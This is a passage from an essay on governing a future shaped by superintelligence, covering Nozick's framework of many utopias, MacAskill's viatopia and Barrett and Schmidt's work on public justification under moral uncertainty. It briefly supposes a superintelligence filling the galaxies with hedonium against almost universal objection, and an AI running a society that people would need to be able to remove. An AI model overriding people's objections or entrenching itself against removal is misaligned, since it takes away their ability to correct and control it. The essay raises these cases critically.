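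Refusing to choose a future is also a choice, because existing rules, or whoever moves first, will then determine who may create minds or claim galaxies. But some choices leave far more for other people to decide. A later generation can repeal a ban on claiming distant galaxies, but it can't bring back people who were replaced with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

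### Many utopias under one set of rules

Robert Nozick proposed a framework for many utopias in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that one kind of community could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses. Under his framework, anyone may start a community, join one that accepts them, or leave, but nobody may impose one on others. A monastery or a commune can have strict internal rules because its members chose them.

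Nozick contrasted designing the best society with filtering, in which people try many kinds of communities and abandon the ones they dislike. Filtering uses what members know about their own lives, which makes Hayek's knowledge problem less serious, and it allows people's goals to change. A superintelligence would also have a more modest job, since it would protect the right to leave and prevent conquest without ranking the communities.

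Digital minds would be a problem for the framework, because the right to leave protects only those who might want to leave, and a community could create minds that never would. Someone would have to decide whether such minds are members or victims, and whether animals count. The framework was supposed to leave moral questions like these open.

Unequal growth is another difficulty. Suppose two communities begin with equal resources, and one doubles its resources every ten years by settling unclaimed planets while the other stays the same size. After a century the first has 1,024 times as much as the second, or 99.9% of the total. If it consists of total-view hedonists, most of the settled universe could become hedonium without anyone conquering or trapping anyone else. A rule for sharing out unclaimed space could prevent this, but it would need its own justification. Whoever enforces the framework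 must also be stronger than every community in it, so people still need some protection against the enforcer.

### A place to stop on the way

MacAskill proposes viatopia, a society that hasn't reached its final form but is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows a good education will keep her options open. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia.

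To describe it, MacAskill adapts John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things rational people want whatever else they want. A society's primary goods might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risks of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions that help people guide society's direction, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging debate so that better arguments win over time. He presents the list as provisional.

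Viatopia is a better aim than a finished utopia for people who know they may be wrong. But it doesn't avoid disagreement about ends, because people need some idea of a near-best future to judge whether society is on track for one. A hedonist might say a peaceful, reflective society was heading the wrong way if it was growing fond of ordinary human life. Some of the goods on the list, particularly wealth and technology, are as useful to a tyrant as to anyone else.

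Another item is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn viatopia's institutions. This sensibly protects against a coup, but it would also protect any mistakes in the institutions. As Popper's test suggests, people should be able to remove whoever runs viatopia, including an AI that sincerely believes it is keeping their options open.

### Rules that people could accept

When people who disagree about ethics have to live under common rules, those rules need a justification that doesn't assume one side is right. Many liberal philosophers hold that a government may enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person. In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, Barrett and Schmidt (2024) ask whether moral uncertainty supports this principle, assuming that governments should maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC).

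They give four reasons for the test. When reasonable people reject a law, there is a significant chance that they are right. The philosophers who defend public justification may also be right that imposing such a law is disrespectful or damages trust. Many moral theories treat coercion as a reason against a law, and no plausible theory treats its absence as a reason against leaving people alone. Finally, the test should be easy to pass. A law passes if people find it tolerable or better than nothing, so it fails only if some reasonable person considers it very bad.

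One of their examples has two equally credible moral views and three possible laws. Having no law is disastrous on both views. Law 1 is acceptable on both, while Laws 2 and 3 are each great on one view and disastrous on the other. If great scores 10, acceptable 5 and disastrous −100, Law 1 has an expected score of 5, and Laws 2 and 3 each have an expected score of −45. MEC therefore picks Law 1, which is also the only law that passes the low bar.

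The principle of public justification fails when people disagree about who counts. Factory farming kills more than 100 billion animals a year. Barrett and Schmidt argue that someone with only 5% credence that this is wrong should still find it disastrous in expectation, even though some reasonable people would reject any strong law against it. The same difficulty arises with people in the far future. They conclude that public justification should carry substantial weight, and more when objections are stronger or more numerous, but that very high stakes can override it.

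This seems about right for ordinary governments, but for a superintelligence the exception could cover nearly everything that matters. Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), the total view can outweigh its rivals even with 1% credence, so the machine could fill the galaxies with hedonium despite almost universal objection.

Barrett and Schmidt suggest that philosophers also study public justification under bargaining approaches to moral uncertainty. This question may matter more for AI than for governments. In a Nash bargain, the total view's enormous stakes would give it no extra influence, and the other theories could block any plan that left them worse off than they would be with no agreement.
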